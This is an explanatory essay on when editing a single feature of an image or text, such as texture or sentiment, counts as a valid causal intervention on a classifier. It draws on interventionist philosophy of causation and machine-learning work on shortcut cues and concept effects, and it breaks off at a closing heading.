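# What counts as a valid intervention on a single feature of natural data

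## What is an intervention, and why edit a single feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns a label, such as "cat". Researchers who want to know what the label depends on often edit the picture. For example, they give a photographed cat the skin of an elephant, leave its outline alone, and check whether the label changes. Others turn a favourable film review into a hostile one and compare a model's output before and after. When the output changes, they attribute the change to the property they edited, which is texture in the first case and sentiment in the second. This causal claim holds only if the edit was an intervention on that property alone. But a picture's texture and outline both depend on the same pixels, just as a review's sentiment and subject depend on the same words. What counts as a valid intervention under those conditions is a question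 for philosophy and statistics as much as for machine learning.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Natural data may not reveal which property a classifier uses. Suppose every image has a shape $s$ and a texture $t$, each 0 or 1. Shape 0 is the outline of a cat and shape 1 that of an elephant; texture 0 is fur and texture 1 is wrinkled skin. Cats have fur and elephants have wrinkled skin, so the training data contain only $(s,t) = (0,0)$, with the label 0, and $(1,1)$, with the label 1. A classifier that outputs $s$ and one that outputs $t$ both get every training image right. Collecting more photographs does not help, because every new one also has $s = t$. The two classifiers can be told apart with a *constructed input*, an image that someone has edited or synthesised instead of drawing it from the natural data. On $(1,0)$, an elephant's outline filled with cat fur, the shape classifier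 returns 1 and the texture classifier returns 0.

Shape and texture are two of the four yes-or-no rules that fit both training cases. The four rules differ only on the two combinations that don't occur in natural data.

| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| texture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both must be 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| either may be 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

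A classifier that answers 1 on (1,0) might follow the shape rule or the "either" rule, and we also need its answer on (0,1) to tell which.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) call a training set of this kind "diagonal" in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, because its images lie on the diagonal of the grid of all combinations. They trained three types of neural network on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape and other cues all predicted the label equally well, then tested the networks on the whole grid. All three relied on colour. Their accuracy was near 100% when the researchers labelled the test images by colour, but two of them scored at chance (about 33%) under any other labelling.

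The training data alone do not determine which feature a network uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages that pair a handwritten digit with a small photograph, both predictive in training. A network with the standard activation function (the simple function that each unit applies to its input) relied only on the digit, and did no better than chance when only the photograph carried information. Networks with learned activation functions relied more on one image or the other. So two networks with the same training data can learn different rules, and nobody can tell from the training images which rule a given network has.

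### Features and the process behind them

A *feature* is a property of an input that can be written as a function of its pixels or words. (In research on the inside of neural networks, the word can also mean a single neuron or a direction in a network's activations; *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists several such uses.) *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses a simple feature that equals 1 if the image contains a complete row of black pixels and 0 otherwise. Texture is also a feature, since the pixels determine its value, although nobody has an equally simple formula for it. The feature that an edit is meant to change is the *target feature*, and those it is meant to leave unchanged are the *remaining features*.

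The *data-generating process* is the causal process in the world that produces natural inputs. For a photograph, it includes the objects in front of the camera, the light, the angle and the camera's processing. For a review, it includes the product, the reviewer's opinion of it and the reviewer's writing style.

A *structural causal model* writes such a process as a list of equations, one for each variable the model explains, with that variable on the left and its direct causes on the right. Most models add a noise term for whatever they leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if the gas is connected. The flame level equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat's doneness equals the flame level if there is meat on the grill. When all three conditions hold,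 turning the knob to 3 makes the meat well done.

We intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with "flame = 1" and leaving the rest of the list unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $do(\text{flame} = 1)$. The *do* distinguishes the intervention from observing a low flame, which would let us infer that the gas is low. We can't infer anything about the gas from a flame we set ourselves.

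An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes, and affects the outcome only through that variable. The philosopher James Woodward has turned this requirement into exact conditions. The method also assumes that the other equations stay the same when the variable is set. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and warn that real systems can violate it, for example when giving patients a treatment changes how they report their symptoms.

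### Seeing and setting

Which of the two quantities matters depends on the goal. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) gives the example of red wine and heart attacks. Suppose that moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks only because their social position leads them both to drink wine and to have other, healthier habits. An insurer setting premiums can still use the association, since it only has to predict, but an epidemiologist who wants to encourage people to drink wine cannot, because the new drinkers will not have the social position that led to the healthier habits.

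A researcher studying a classifier is in the epidemiologist's place, and the two-bit example gives the arithmetic. Let the classifier follow the shape rule, $f(s,t) = s$, and let half the images be (0,0) and half (1,1). Among images with texture 1 the average output is 1, and among images with texture 0 it is 0. By observation alone, texture seems to make all the difference. Now set the texture and let shape keep its usual distribution, half and half:

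$$E[f \mid do(t=1)] = \tfrac{1}{2} f(0,1) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(1,1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$E[f \mid do(t=0)] = \tfrac{1}{2} f(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(1,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The difference is zero, as it should be for a classifier that ignores texture. But each line contains one term, $f(0,1)$ or $f(1,0)$, that we can't compute from any natural image.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same function and distribution to criticize a popular method of explaining a model's output by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. The irrelevant input's credit is plus or minus one quarter if the calculation averages over what one would *observe* given an input's value, but zero if it averages over what would happen on *setting* that value.

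### Potential outcomes, and which half is missing

Statisticians often express the same ideas using *potential outcomes*. For a person who may or may not join a job-training programme, $Y(1)$ is their employment outcome if they join and $Y(0)$ is their outcome if they do not. The causal effect for that person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, but nobody can observe both terms. Wang and colleagues explain that comparing people who joined with people who did not is no substitute, because education and motivation may raise both the chance of joining and the chance of finding work. Such common causes of treatment and outcome *confound* the comparison.

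With a classifier, the outcome is never missing, because anyone who has the program can run it on two images and record both outputs. But the second input is missing, an image that matches the first in everything except texture. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines its quantities accordingly. The paper studies reward models, which are programs that score a language model's responses as a stand-in for human preferences. It uses $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ for two versions of a response that differ only in the target feature. The reward model can score both, but the data set contains only one of them.

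Confounding also changes form. Once a classifier is trained and fixed, the world can influence its output only through the image, so a hidden motivation or social position cannot affect the output by another route. But features within the image can still be confounded. *Confounding of features* means that two features occur together so regularly that we cannot tell from the data which one a classifier uses. In the two-bit example, the confounding is complete. Statisticians would say that overlap fails, meaning that some values of the target feature never occur with some settings of the remaining features.

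Weaker confounding can mislead too. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Nine in ten horizontal bars were red and nine in ten vertical bars were green. A method based on correlations gave colour an importance score of 1.0, but recolouring each bar and changing nothing else left the network's predictions the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. This may be because one bar in ten broke the pattern, so a colour rule would have made mistakes in training, whereas the two-bit data contains no such exceptions.

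### An intervention on what?

Two causal systems are in play here, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. One is the world that produced the image. The other is the classifier that reads it. Goyal and colleagues write the first as

$$I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I)$$

where the $C$'s are concepts, such as the presence of a car or the time of day, $\epsilon_I$ is noise, and $g$ is the process that turns them into an image $I$. The second is the classifier $f$, which turns $I$ into an output $f(I)$. Researchers can inspect $f$ and run it as often as they like. For natural photographs they know $g$ poorly.

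An edit acts where the two systems meet. Putting elephant skin on a photograph of a cat changes the photograph without affecting any cat. Chalupka and colleagues use a separate symbol, $man(I=i)$, for an operation that replaces the image and leaves the world that produced it unchanged. In their main example, a hidden cause puts a vertical bar into an image and separately makes the viewer more likely to behave in a certain way. The bar therefore predicts the behaviour, but painting a bar into an image does not cause the behaviour, because it doesn't change the hidden cause.

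Feeding an input to a classifier is always an intervention on the input, because the researcher sets the array of numbers regardless of what normally determines it. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the values that someone plugs into the algorithm, and conclude that causal relations among the true features do not matter for this purpose. It is enough to know that the inputs cause the output. Their argument works because each of their variables has its own entry in the input, which can be changed while the others stay fixed. In a real image, the entries are pixels, and texture has no entry of its own. The notation (1,0) is misleading because it lists shape and texture as if either could be overwritten directly, when only pixels can be, and a great many different images would count as (1,0).

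It is trivial to say whether an edit is an intervention on the input, but harder to say whether it is an intervention on the *feature*. This problem arises with human readers as well as classifiers. If an experimenter shows voters randomly chosen candidate biographies, the random choice makes this a proper intervention on the biography. But as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out, researchers usually want the effect of something in the text, such as a mention of military service, and can randomise only whole texts. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about course descriptions and enrolment. The enrolment that would follow from one exact paragraph is well defined but of little use, because no one wants to give every course the same paragraph. Instructors want to know which features of a description attract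 students, and changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning.

Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention using two features of an image, the target feature $C$ and the other feature that matters, $S$. The intervention $do(C=c')$ replaces an image $i$ with some image $i'$ for which $C(i') = c'$ and $S(i') = S(i)$. The pixels can change in any way, as long as the target feature takes its new value and the other feature keeps its old one. Chalupka and colleagues concede that sometimes no such image exists. Goyal and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about the world, that one can change a single concept and leave all the others the same, and note that it may fail when concepts exclude one another.

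The two definitions describe slightly different acts. Goyal and colleagues treat a concept as a cause of the image, so an intervention means running the generating process again with one cause changed. Chalupka and colleagues treat a feature as a function of the image, so an intervention means picking a different image. In a film review, for example, the reviewer's low opinion of the film is a cause of the text, while the hostility of the wording is a feature of the text. Swapping "hated" for "loved" changes the wording but not the reviewer's opinion.

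### What the edits are for

Researchers use constructed inputs in two ways, one of which is to diagnose an existing classifier. Reber and colleagues explain that natural examples are unsuitable for this because other features can vary along with the one being studied. Suppose the negative responses in a data set also tend to contain more typing errors. Comparing the average reward of positive and negative responses then measures the effect of typing errors along with that of sentiment, and can show a large effect even for a reward model that ignores sentiment. They therefore have a language model rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment. If the rewriting also corrects the typing errors, it makes an *off-target change*, a change to a feature other than the one being edited, and the comparison again mixes the two effects.

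The other use is to train a new classifier. Chalupka and colleagues suggested adding manipulated images to the training data in the hope of better generalisation. In the two-bit example, adding (1,0) with the label 1 eliminates the texture rule and the "both" rule, and also adding (0,1) with the label 0 leaves only the shape rule. The researcher has to choose these labels, because natural data has none for images such as an elephant covered in cat fur.

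Two pairs of features recur in this work. For images, the pair is shape and texture, roughly the outline of an object and the pattern of its surface. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) traces the standard test to Geirhos and colleagues (2019), who used *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

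For text, the pair is sentiment and topic. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) describe product reviews in which books and films may differ both in how often people buy them and in how often reviewers praise them. They model the sentiment a reader perceives and the review's other attributes as functions of the same words. Some words are easy to assign, such as "loved" to sentiment and "book" to topic. A word like "gripping" is harder because it expresses praise but also suggests that the product is a novel rather than, say, a kettle. Natural reviews may not help to sort out such words because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not.

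## Can one feature change alone when all depend on the same pixels or words?

Woodward stated his conditions on an intervention in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and the philosopher Michael Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes them in full. They relate three variables: a supposed cause X, an effect Y, and I, which stands for whatever the experimenter does to X. For the cat in elephant skin, X is the texture of the image, Y is the classifier's output, and I records which texture the researcher told the editing program to put in. I is an *intervention variable* for X with respect to Y if and only if:

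1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for the other causes of X, so that at certain values of I, X depends on I alone.
3. Every path of causes from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y along a path that bypasses X.

Any edit that puts wrinkled skin where the fur was meets the requirement that I causes X, but a filter that only tints the cat grey does not. The switch condition also requires that, after the edit, the animal in front of the camera makes no difference to the texture. A program that blends elephant skin with the original fur at half strength fails this condition, because the result still depends on whether the cat was long-haired. Not everyone thinks the switch condition matters. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, points out that most biomedical experiments don't fix the value of anything,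 since making a gene more active raises the amount of its product without setting it at a chosen level. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, leave the condition out because the rest of the theory works without it.

An edit can change the texture exactly as intended and still break the condition on paths. Suppose the program also smears the cat's outline. The output may then change because of the smear, which is a path from I to Y that bypasses texture. An intervention is *fat-handed* if it also changes other causes of the outcome, as this edit changes shape.

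The independence condition concerns which images get which texture. A researcher might put elephant skin only on cats with crisp outlines, because the results look better, and leave the blurry cats with their fur. The images with elephant skin would then have clearer shapes than the ones with fur, even though no edit changed a shape, and shape may also affect the output. Either assigning textures at random or comparing each image with its own edited version deals with this problem.

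Woodward then defines causation through interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. The intervention has to be possible, but nobody needs to have the tools to carry it out.

### The pixels as a rival cause

Philosophers say that a higher-level property *supervenes* on a lower-level basis if the property cannot change unless the basis does. An image's texture supervenes on its pixels, because two images with different textures never have the same pixels. The pixels can change without changing the texture, though. A cat's fur still looks like fur after one pixel is brightened slightly. The sentiment of a review supervenes on its words in the same way.

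This is hard to reconcile with the condition on paths, because the pixels are themselves a cause of the output. Baumgartner's argument addresses an older version of this problem. A decision to raise one's arm supervenes on some process in the brain, and that process causes the arm to rise. The question is whether the decision causes it too. The argument runs as follows when texture replaces the decision, pixels replace the brain process, and the classifier's output replaces the arm's movement.

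1. If texture causes the output, then some possible intervention changes texture and is independent of every cause of the output that bypasses texture.
2. Texture supervenes on the pixels without being identical to them, and supervenience is not causation, so neither causes the other.
3. The pixels cause the output.
4. So the pixels have a path to the output that bypasses texture (from 2 and 3).
5. So an intervention on texture would have to be independent of the pixels (from 1 and 4).
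6. But every change in texture comes with a change in the pixels (from 2), so no such intervention is possible.
7. So texture does not cause the output.

The rule about holding other variables fixed leads to the same conclusion, because it would require changing the texture without changing any pixel. Leaving the pixels out of the diagram doesn't avoid the problem, since Woodward's definition of an intervention covers every cause of the outcome, including those not in the model. The argument isn't specific to texture, so if it is sound, shape, sentiment and topic have never affected the output of any program either.

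Baumgartner rejects the conclusion about minds because he thinks scientific investigation has to settle whether mental states have physical effects. Since the argument is valid, he doubts one of its premises. Either Woodward's definition is too strict, or mental properties reduce to physical ones.

The premise that the lower level causes the outcome is simply true of a classifier, because the program receives only pixels. For brains, it depends on the general doctrine that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The premise that the higher level is distinct from the lower looks much weaker for a classifier than for a brain. The fur in a photograph has no powers that its pixels lack, whereas many philosophers hold that a decision cannot be reduced to a state of the brain.

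### Letting the pixels vary

Woodward responded by revising his conditions. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011, final version 2015), he argued that the exclusion argument rests on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner gives the revised wording in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. A path from the intervention I to Y may now run through X or through anything tied to X by supervenience or definition, and the intervention may be correlated with causes of Y that lie on such a path. A researcher testing whether X causes Y holds the ordinary other causes fixed, but not the supervenience basis of X or of Y.

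The main support for the change is an example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which protects against it. It is arithmetically impossible to change the total while holding both kinds fixed, and this impossibility tells us nothing about whether total cholesterol affects the heart. Raising the total also has different effects depending on which kind rises, but that is a problem about choosing variables. Drug trials give similar support, since no researcher concludes that a drug is useless because its large-scale properties can't be varied while its chemistry stays the same. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, still holds that an intervention on the higher-level variable changes its basis at the same time, and that the basis is not a confounder.

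Baumgartner accepts the cholesterol example but denies that it applies to minds. Total cholesterol is nothing more than its two parts, so it has no separate influence that could mix with theirs. A mental property that does not reduce to the brain might have one. He adds that the revised conditions always favour a diagram in which the mental property has some causal influence over one in which only the brain does, although the only experiment that could separate the two, changing the mind while holding the brain fixed, is impossible.

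Both points matter much less for images. Pixels determine texture, just as the parts of total cholesterol determine the total, but a researcher who edits textures wants to know which differences among pixels the classifier responds to, not whether texture adds anything to the pixels. Rival answers to that question do make different predictions, as the shape rule and the texture rule did for an elephant's outline filled with cat fur.

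Gebharter and Sekatskaya give a version of the exclusion argument that avoids putting a property and its basis in the same model. It starts with a set of variables in which a mental variable M causes E and M's basis P is absent. Replacing M with P gives an equally legitimate set, in which P causes E. The same replacement shows that whatever causes M also causes P. Any supposed intervention on M therefore also changes P, which causes E by a separate path, so it is not an intervention. They loosen Woodward's conditions to allow side paths along which nothing changes, but they make no exception for the basis, which is the exception in dispute. They avoid the exclusion problem by weakening supervenience to a probabilistic relation. This doesn't work for pixels, because the same pixels always produce the same computed texture.

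One has to read Woodward's exception narrowly when several features share a basis, such as pixels. Every edit affects the classifier through the pixels, including a texture edit that also smears the cat's outline. If that were enough to excuse the smear, no edit could be fat-handed. The smear still counts against the edit because shape is a separate cause of the output, and neither shape nor texture supervenes on the other. A texture edit may change the pixels as needed, but it must keep the shape the same.

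### Comparable groups instead of fixed variables

Baetu rejects the exception. If an intervention changes a property and its basis together, the result fits two explanations, and disallowing one of them doesn't make the result conclusive. Baetu would instead drop the requirement to hold variables fixed. That requirement suits an experiment that compares one system before and after treatment, where anything else that changes could be responsible. Most laboratory experiments run two comparable systems side by side and treat only one. The background can then change, as long as it changes in the same way in both systems, and researchers don't need to list what it includes.

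A classifier's outputs are easy to compare because the same frozen program processes the original cat image and the edited one. But the comparison only establishes that the *edit* changed the output. Baetu separately requires that the intervention change its intended target and nothing else, and describes how laboratories check this with sham treatments. If researchers add a virus to a suspension of cells by gently shaking it, they shake the control cells as well. The equivalent for the cat image would be to run it through the same editing program with cat fur as the new texture.

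Baetu concedes that when one variable supervenes on another, comparable groups don't settle which of the two an intervention acted on, and thinks only more information about what the variables refer to can settle it. So for edited images, the proposal removes the need to hold the pixels fixed, which Woodward had already removed in another way, but it doesn't reduce the problem of the smeared outline.

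### Two features of a two-pixel image

What remains is whether texture can change without shape. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, gives a general condition for variables to be distinct enough to stand in causal relations. A set of variables satisfies *independent fixability* if it is possible to set each of them to any of its values together with any values of the others. For two features $s$ and $t$ of an input $x$, this means that for every value $a$ that $s$ can take and every value $b$ that $t$ can take, there is some input with

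$$s(x) = a \quad \text{and} \quad t(x) = b.$$

The input can be any array of pixels, including one that doesn't occur in natural data. Woodward uses "possible" more broadly than "causally possible", ruling out only combinations that logic, mathematics, the meanings of the terms or the structure of the state space excludes. Independent fixability can therefore hold even when overlap fails. For example, the natural data may contain no image of a cat's outline with elephant skin, but someone can still draw one.

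Take an image of two pixels, each light (0) or dark (1), and three of its features.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Is the left pixel dark? | Do the pixels differ? | How many are dark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | 2 |

In a two-pixel image, whether the left pixel is dark and whether the pixels differ both depend on the left pixel. The two features are still independently fixable, because all four combinations of answers occur. Darkening only the left pixel of an all-light image also makes the pixels differ, but this can be avoided by darkening the right pixel too. Features that share pixels can therefore change separately, though this sometimes requires editing more pixels. Woodward gives a similar example from mechanics. Momentum is mass times the rate at which position changes, so the two may sound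 logically connected, but a particle at any position can have any momentum.

Two pixels that can each be light or dark differ only when exactly one is dark, so the number of dark pixels determines whether they differ. No edit can make them differ without changing that number. But darkening two light pixels at once changes the number from 0 to 2, and the pixels still match. Whether the pixels differ therefore supervenes on the number of dark pixels, but not the reverse.

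In a two-pixel image, the number of dark pixels and the darkness of the left pixel are partly tied. They fail independent fixability because an image with two dark pixels can't have a light one on the left. But if exactly one pixel is dark, swapping the two changes the left pixel and keeps the number at 1. Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires only some possible intervention with the other variables held at some value, so a partial tie can still allow a valid edit if the researcher starts from a suitable image.

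### Ties by definition, causation and correlation

Two features may occur together because of what their names mean, because one causes the other, or because something else links them. No edit can break a link that holds by definition. In Woodward's example, nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Similarly, if a researcher defines a review's sentiment as its number of praising words, changing the sentiment is the same thing as changing that number.

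Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* finds two answers in Woodward's work to questions like what effect the number of praising words has when sentiment is held fixed. On Baumgartner's reading of the 2003 definition, a variable that nobody could possibly manipulate in the required way is not a cause, so the claim that the count has an effect of its own is false. By 2008 Woodward was writing that such claims are ill-defined. The later view seems better for edited inputs. An effect of zero would be a finding about one classifier, and another might give a different result, but the effect of the count is undefined for every classifier because the count can't be changed in the required way.

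Three features can also be tied together even when no two of them determine each other. Suppose the sentiment score is the number of praising words minus the number of hostile ones. An editor can add two praising words and keep the score by also adding two hostile words, but can't add praising words while keeping both the score and the number of hostile words fixed. Similarly, nobody can change low-density cholesterol while holding total and high-density cholesterol fixed. So whether an edit is possible depends on all the features it must leave unchanged.

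Baetu doubts that the cholesterol equation is a definition. If it means that all the cholesterol in the blood travels in one of two forms, it is a claim about bodies and could be false. The same ambiguity affects sentiment. A researcher might define sentiment as the attitude that readers take the reviewer to have, and use the count of praising words only to measure it. Sentiment is then tied much less closely to the word count. "A thrilling evening, if you enjoy watching paint dry" contains a praising word but is hostile. An edit can change one without the other, and the result will also show how poorly the count measures sentiment.

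Causal ties are different because someone can break them by overriding the mechanism. In Woodward's example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the currents through the membrane, and the currents affect the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value whatever the currents do. This stopped the currents from influencing the voltage, so they could measure how the voltage influenced the currents.

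Age and grey hair are also causally linked. In a finished photograph, wrinkles and hair colour are patterns of pixels and neither causes the other, so an editor can easily give an eighty-year-old brown hair. If one instead reruns the process that produced the photograph, as in Goyal and colleagues' definition of an intervention, making the person older also turns the hair grey unless someone holds its colour fixed. Either way, keeping the hair brown shows ageing without one of its normal consequences, so the comparison no longer measures the effect of ageing as it ordinarily happens.

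Features that are merely correlated are the easiest to change separately. Cows often appear on grass because farmers keep them there, but a cow on a beach still looks like a cow, and replacing the grass with sand can produce a picture that a camera could have taken. The old background may still leave traces on the cow, though. Tall grass hides hooves, so a cow cut out of a meadow and pasted onto sand may have none, and grass reflects some green light onto the cow's belly. The edit has to undo these small causal effects as well as replace the background, or a classifier may respond to them.

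### Where fine contour belongs

Shape and texture are connected in more than one way. A cat's outline goes with fur because both come from the biology of cats, though neither causes the other in any simple way. An edit can break this connection by filling the outline with elephant skin. Other connections come from what "shape" and "texture" mean, because the same part of an image can count as both. The outline of a long-haired cat consists of the tips of its hairs, which look like a slightly fuzzy boundary from a distance and like the pattern of the fur from close up. Smoothing them away removes some of the texture and some of the contour. The problem is worse for a hedgehog, whose spines make up most of its visible surface and also give it its jagged outline.

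How closely shape and texture are tied depends on their definitions. If shape means the coarse silhouette that remains after heavy blurring, and texture means the fine pattern inside it, then a great many silhouettes can be combined with a great many patterns, and each feature can be set almost independently of the other. But if shape means every visible edge, the wrinkles in elephant skin are part of the shape, so replacing fur with wrinkles changes it. Most uses of the words fall somewhere between, so some changes of texture leave the shape alone and others can't, as with the number of dark pixels and the darkness of the left one. Many new textures would hardly change a short-haired cat's outline, but replacing a Persian cat's fur removes much of its outline.

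## What exactly is changed, and what is everything else?

A short-haired cat's silhouette and surface can mostly change separately, but "change the texture and nothing else" does not specify a single edit. If the new texture is elephant skin, there are countless patterns to choose from, and a classifier may respond to them differently. "Nothing else" is also unclear until someone lists the other features.

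### Two diets with the same total

Total cholesterol, which Woodward used to defend his revised conditions, is also a standard example of a target that people can reach in several ways. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who recommend low-cholesterol diets to prevent heart disease without knowing that total cholesterol includes both harmful low-density and protective high-density cholesterol. Different diets lower each kind by different amounts, so experiments on them give conflicting results.

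Some invented numbers show how bad the conflict can get. Let $L$ and $H$ be a patient's low-density and high-density cholesterol, and suppose the risk of heart disease, in percent, is

$$R = 10 + 0.1L - 0.2H.$$

| | $L$ | $H$ | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15% |
| Diet A | 120 | 50 | 170 | 12% |
| Diet B | 140 | 30 | 170 | 18% |

Both diets lower the total by 30, but diet A lowers the risk by three points and diet B raises it by three. So lowering the total from 200 to 170 has no single effect on the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*, because setting the total does not determine the values of the underlying factors that affect the risk.

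Randomising patients doesn't help. If everyone in the treatment group follows diet A, the trial shows a benefit, but the results don't show that another diet with the same total would have done harm. If half the group follows diet A and half follows the other, the average risk stays at 15% and cholesterol seems not to matter. Spirtes and Scheines consider the whole range of possible effects the most informative answer. A researcher could also weight the possibilities by their probability, or answer "can't tell". A single number is misleading without a warning that other ways of reaching the same total might have different effects.

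The ambiguity is harmless if every way of reaching the target has the same effect. In their second example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whenever total cholesterol is medium, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium therefore has a *determinate* effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease, which only high-density cholesterol causes, remains indeterminate.

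The same test works for a classifier $f$. Write $t(x)$ for the target feature of an input $x$ and $r(x)$ for all the remaining features together. Setting the target feature has a determinate effect on the output if

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{whenever} \quad t(x) = t(x') \ \text{ and } \ r(x) = r(x').$$

Suppose an edit targets "elephant skin" and the only remaining feature is the silhouette. The edit is unambiguous for a classifier that responds only to silhouettes, because deep and shallow wrinkles give the same output. It is ambiguous for a classifier that responds to the depth of the wrinkles, unless the researcher makes depth part of the target or one of the remaining features. The researcher usually doesn't know in advance which kind of classifier it is.

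Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, likewise say that whether a variable is ill-defined depends on the other variables under study. Total cholesterol is well-defined in a study of how dairy products affect it, but not in a study of heart disease. They also show how an ill-defined variable can lead to false conclusions from observational data. Suppose high-density cholesterol causes disease 1, low-density cholesterol causes disease 2, and researchers measure only total cholesterol and the two diseases. The diseases are unrelated in the population. But among patients with the same total, those without disease 1 probably have less high-density cholesterol, and therefore more low-density cholesterol and a higher rate of disease 2. Given this pattern, standard search algorithms return the false result that the two diseases cause high cholesterol.

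Casini and colleagues catch this error by checking whether the total has any random variation of its own. It has none, because its two parts determine it completely. Their test also requires that the two diseases be unrelated overall, and text will often violate the equivalent condition. For example, long reviews tend to contain more praise and more complaints than short ones.

### "Make this review more negative"

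The crude sentiment score from before is the number of praising words minus the number of hostile ones. A kettle review with three praising words and one hostile word scores 2. Suppose a model predicts how helpful shoppers will find a review by adding 0.1 for every praising or hostile word, so its output for this review is 0.4. An editor has to lower the sentiment score to 0.

The review starts with three praising words and one hostile word, and the prediction is 0.4. Three different edits make the review more negative by the same amount but affect the prediction differently. Deleting two praising words leaves one of each kind, and the prediction falls to 0.2. Adding two hostile words makes three of each, and the prediction rises to 0.6. Replacing one praising word with a hostile one makes two of each, and the prediction stays at 0.4.

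We could settle the matter by telling the editor to keep the number of opinionated words at four, which leaves only the replacement, or to keep the number of hostile words at one, which leaves only the deletion. Holding another feature fixed removes the ambiguity, but the choice of feature also determines what the experiment measures. Likewise, if we hold high-density cholesterol fixed while lowering total cholesterol, we are studying low-density cholesterol.

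Real requests are even less precise. "More negative" might mean more complaints, harsher words for the same complaint, or fainter praise. A language model given this instruction will make one of these changes, and its output doesn't show how the others would have affected the prediction.

### When an intervention is well defined

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes a criterion with two parts. An intervention on X, made in order to learn the effect of X on Y, is well defined if and only if

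1. X has a sufficiently determinate effect on Y under conceivable ideal interventions, the kind that meet Woodward's conditions; and
2. researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, either directly or by some indirect method.

Dong calls this a sketch and doubts that a rigorous definition is possible, because the answer depends on the study's purpose and data. The criterion is still useful because it separates problems that need different remedies.

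One problem is that a variable can be *heterogeneous*, meaning that its effects depend on how someone sets it or on the context. Total cholesterol and the sentiment score are heterogeneous because they add up parts with different effects. The effect of the word "unpredictable" depends on context, since it is praise for a thriller's plot but a serious complaint about a car's steering. Dong doesn't think researchers must discard every heterogeneous variable. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, and restricting the context, for example by studying only thrillers, often reduces the problem.

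People may also disagree about what the variable is. Dong's example is race. If race is partly a matter of ancestry by definition, then changing a girl's race also means changing her ancestors' race, whereas on other views her ancestors stay as they were. Texture raises a milder version of this problem, because it isn't obvious whether texture includes colour, and more photographs won't settle the question. A ginger cat given elephant skin should come out grey if texture includes colour, and wrinkled but still ginger if it doesn't.

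A researcher can stipulate what is changed and what counts as everything else, but the result may then not apply to the feature they wanted to study. Dong discusses an argument that uses an imaginary society whose two racial groups are alike in every other respect that affects wages, so that race alone must explain a gap in pay. Dong objects that race in such a society may no longer be what we wanted to know about. Experiments that use stripes and dots as textures run the same risk, because their results may not carry over to fur even though the intervention is clear.

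The third problem is the fat-handed intervention, which Dong calls ham-handed. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued in 2008 that interventions on obesity are ill defined, because reducing it by exercise and reducing it by diet would lead to different death rates. They recommended studying lifestyles instead. Dong replies that this difference would not show that obesity itself has an indeterminate effect, because exercise may also lower death rates in ways unrelated to weight. Researchers who can estimate that side effect can subtract it. If a texture edit also smears the outline, they could smear some outlines without changing the texture, measure the effect and subtract it. The subtraction is correct only if the effects of the smear and the new texture simply add together, which is far from guaranteed in a neural network.

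Applied to edited inputs, Hernán and Taubman's advice would be to report the effect of the editing procedure and make no claim about the feature. This is safe, and anyone can repeat the procedure by running the same program with the same instruction. But Dong's defence of obesity as a variable applies here too. Knowing the effect of obesity lets researchers connect results from many diets and exercise programmes, and knowing the effect of sentiment would let them predict what a new rewriting instruction will do.

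### Texture and match

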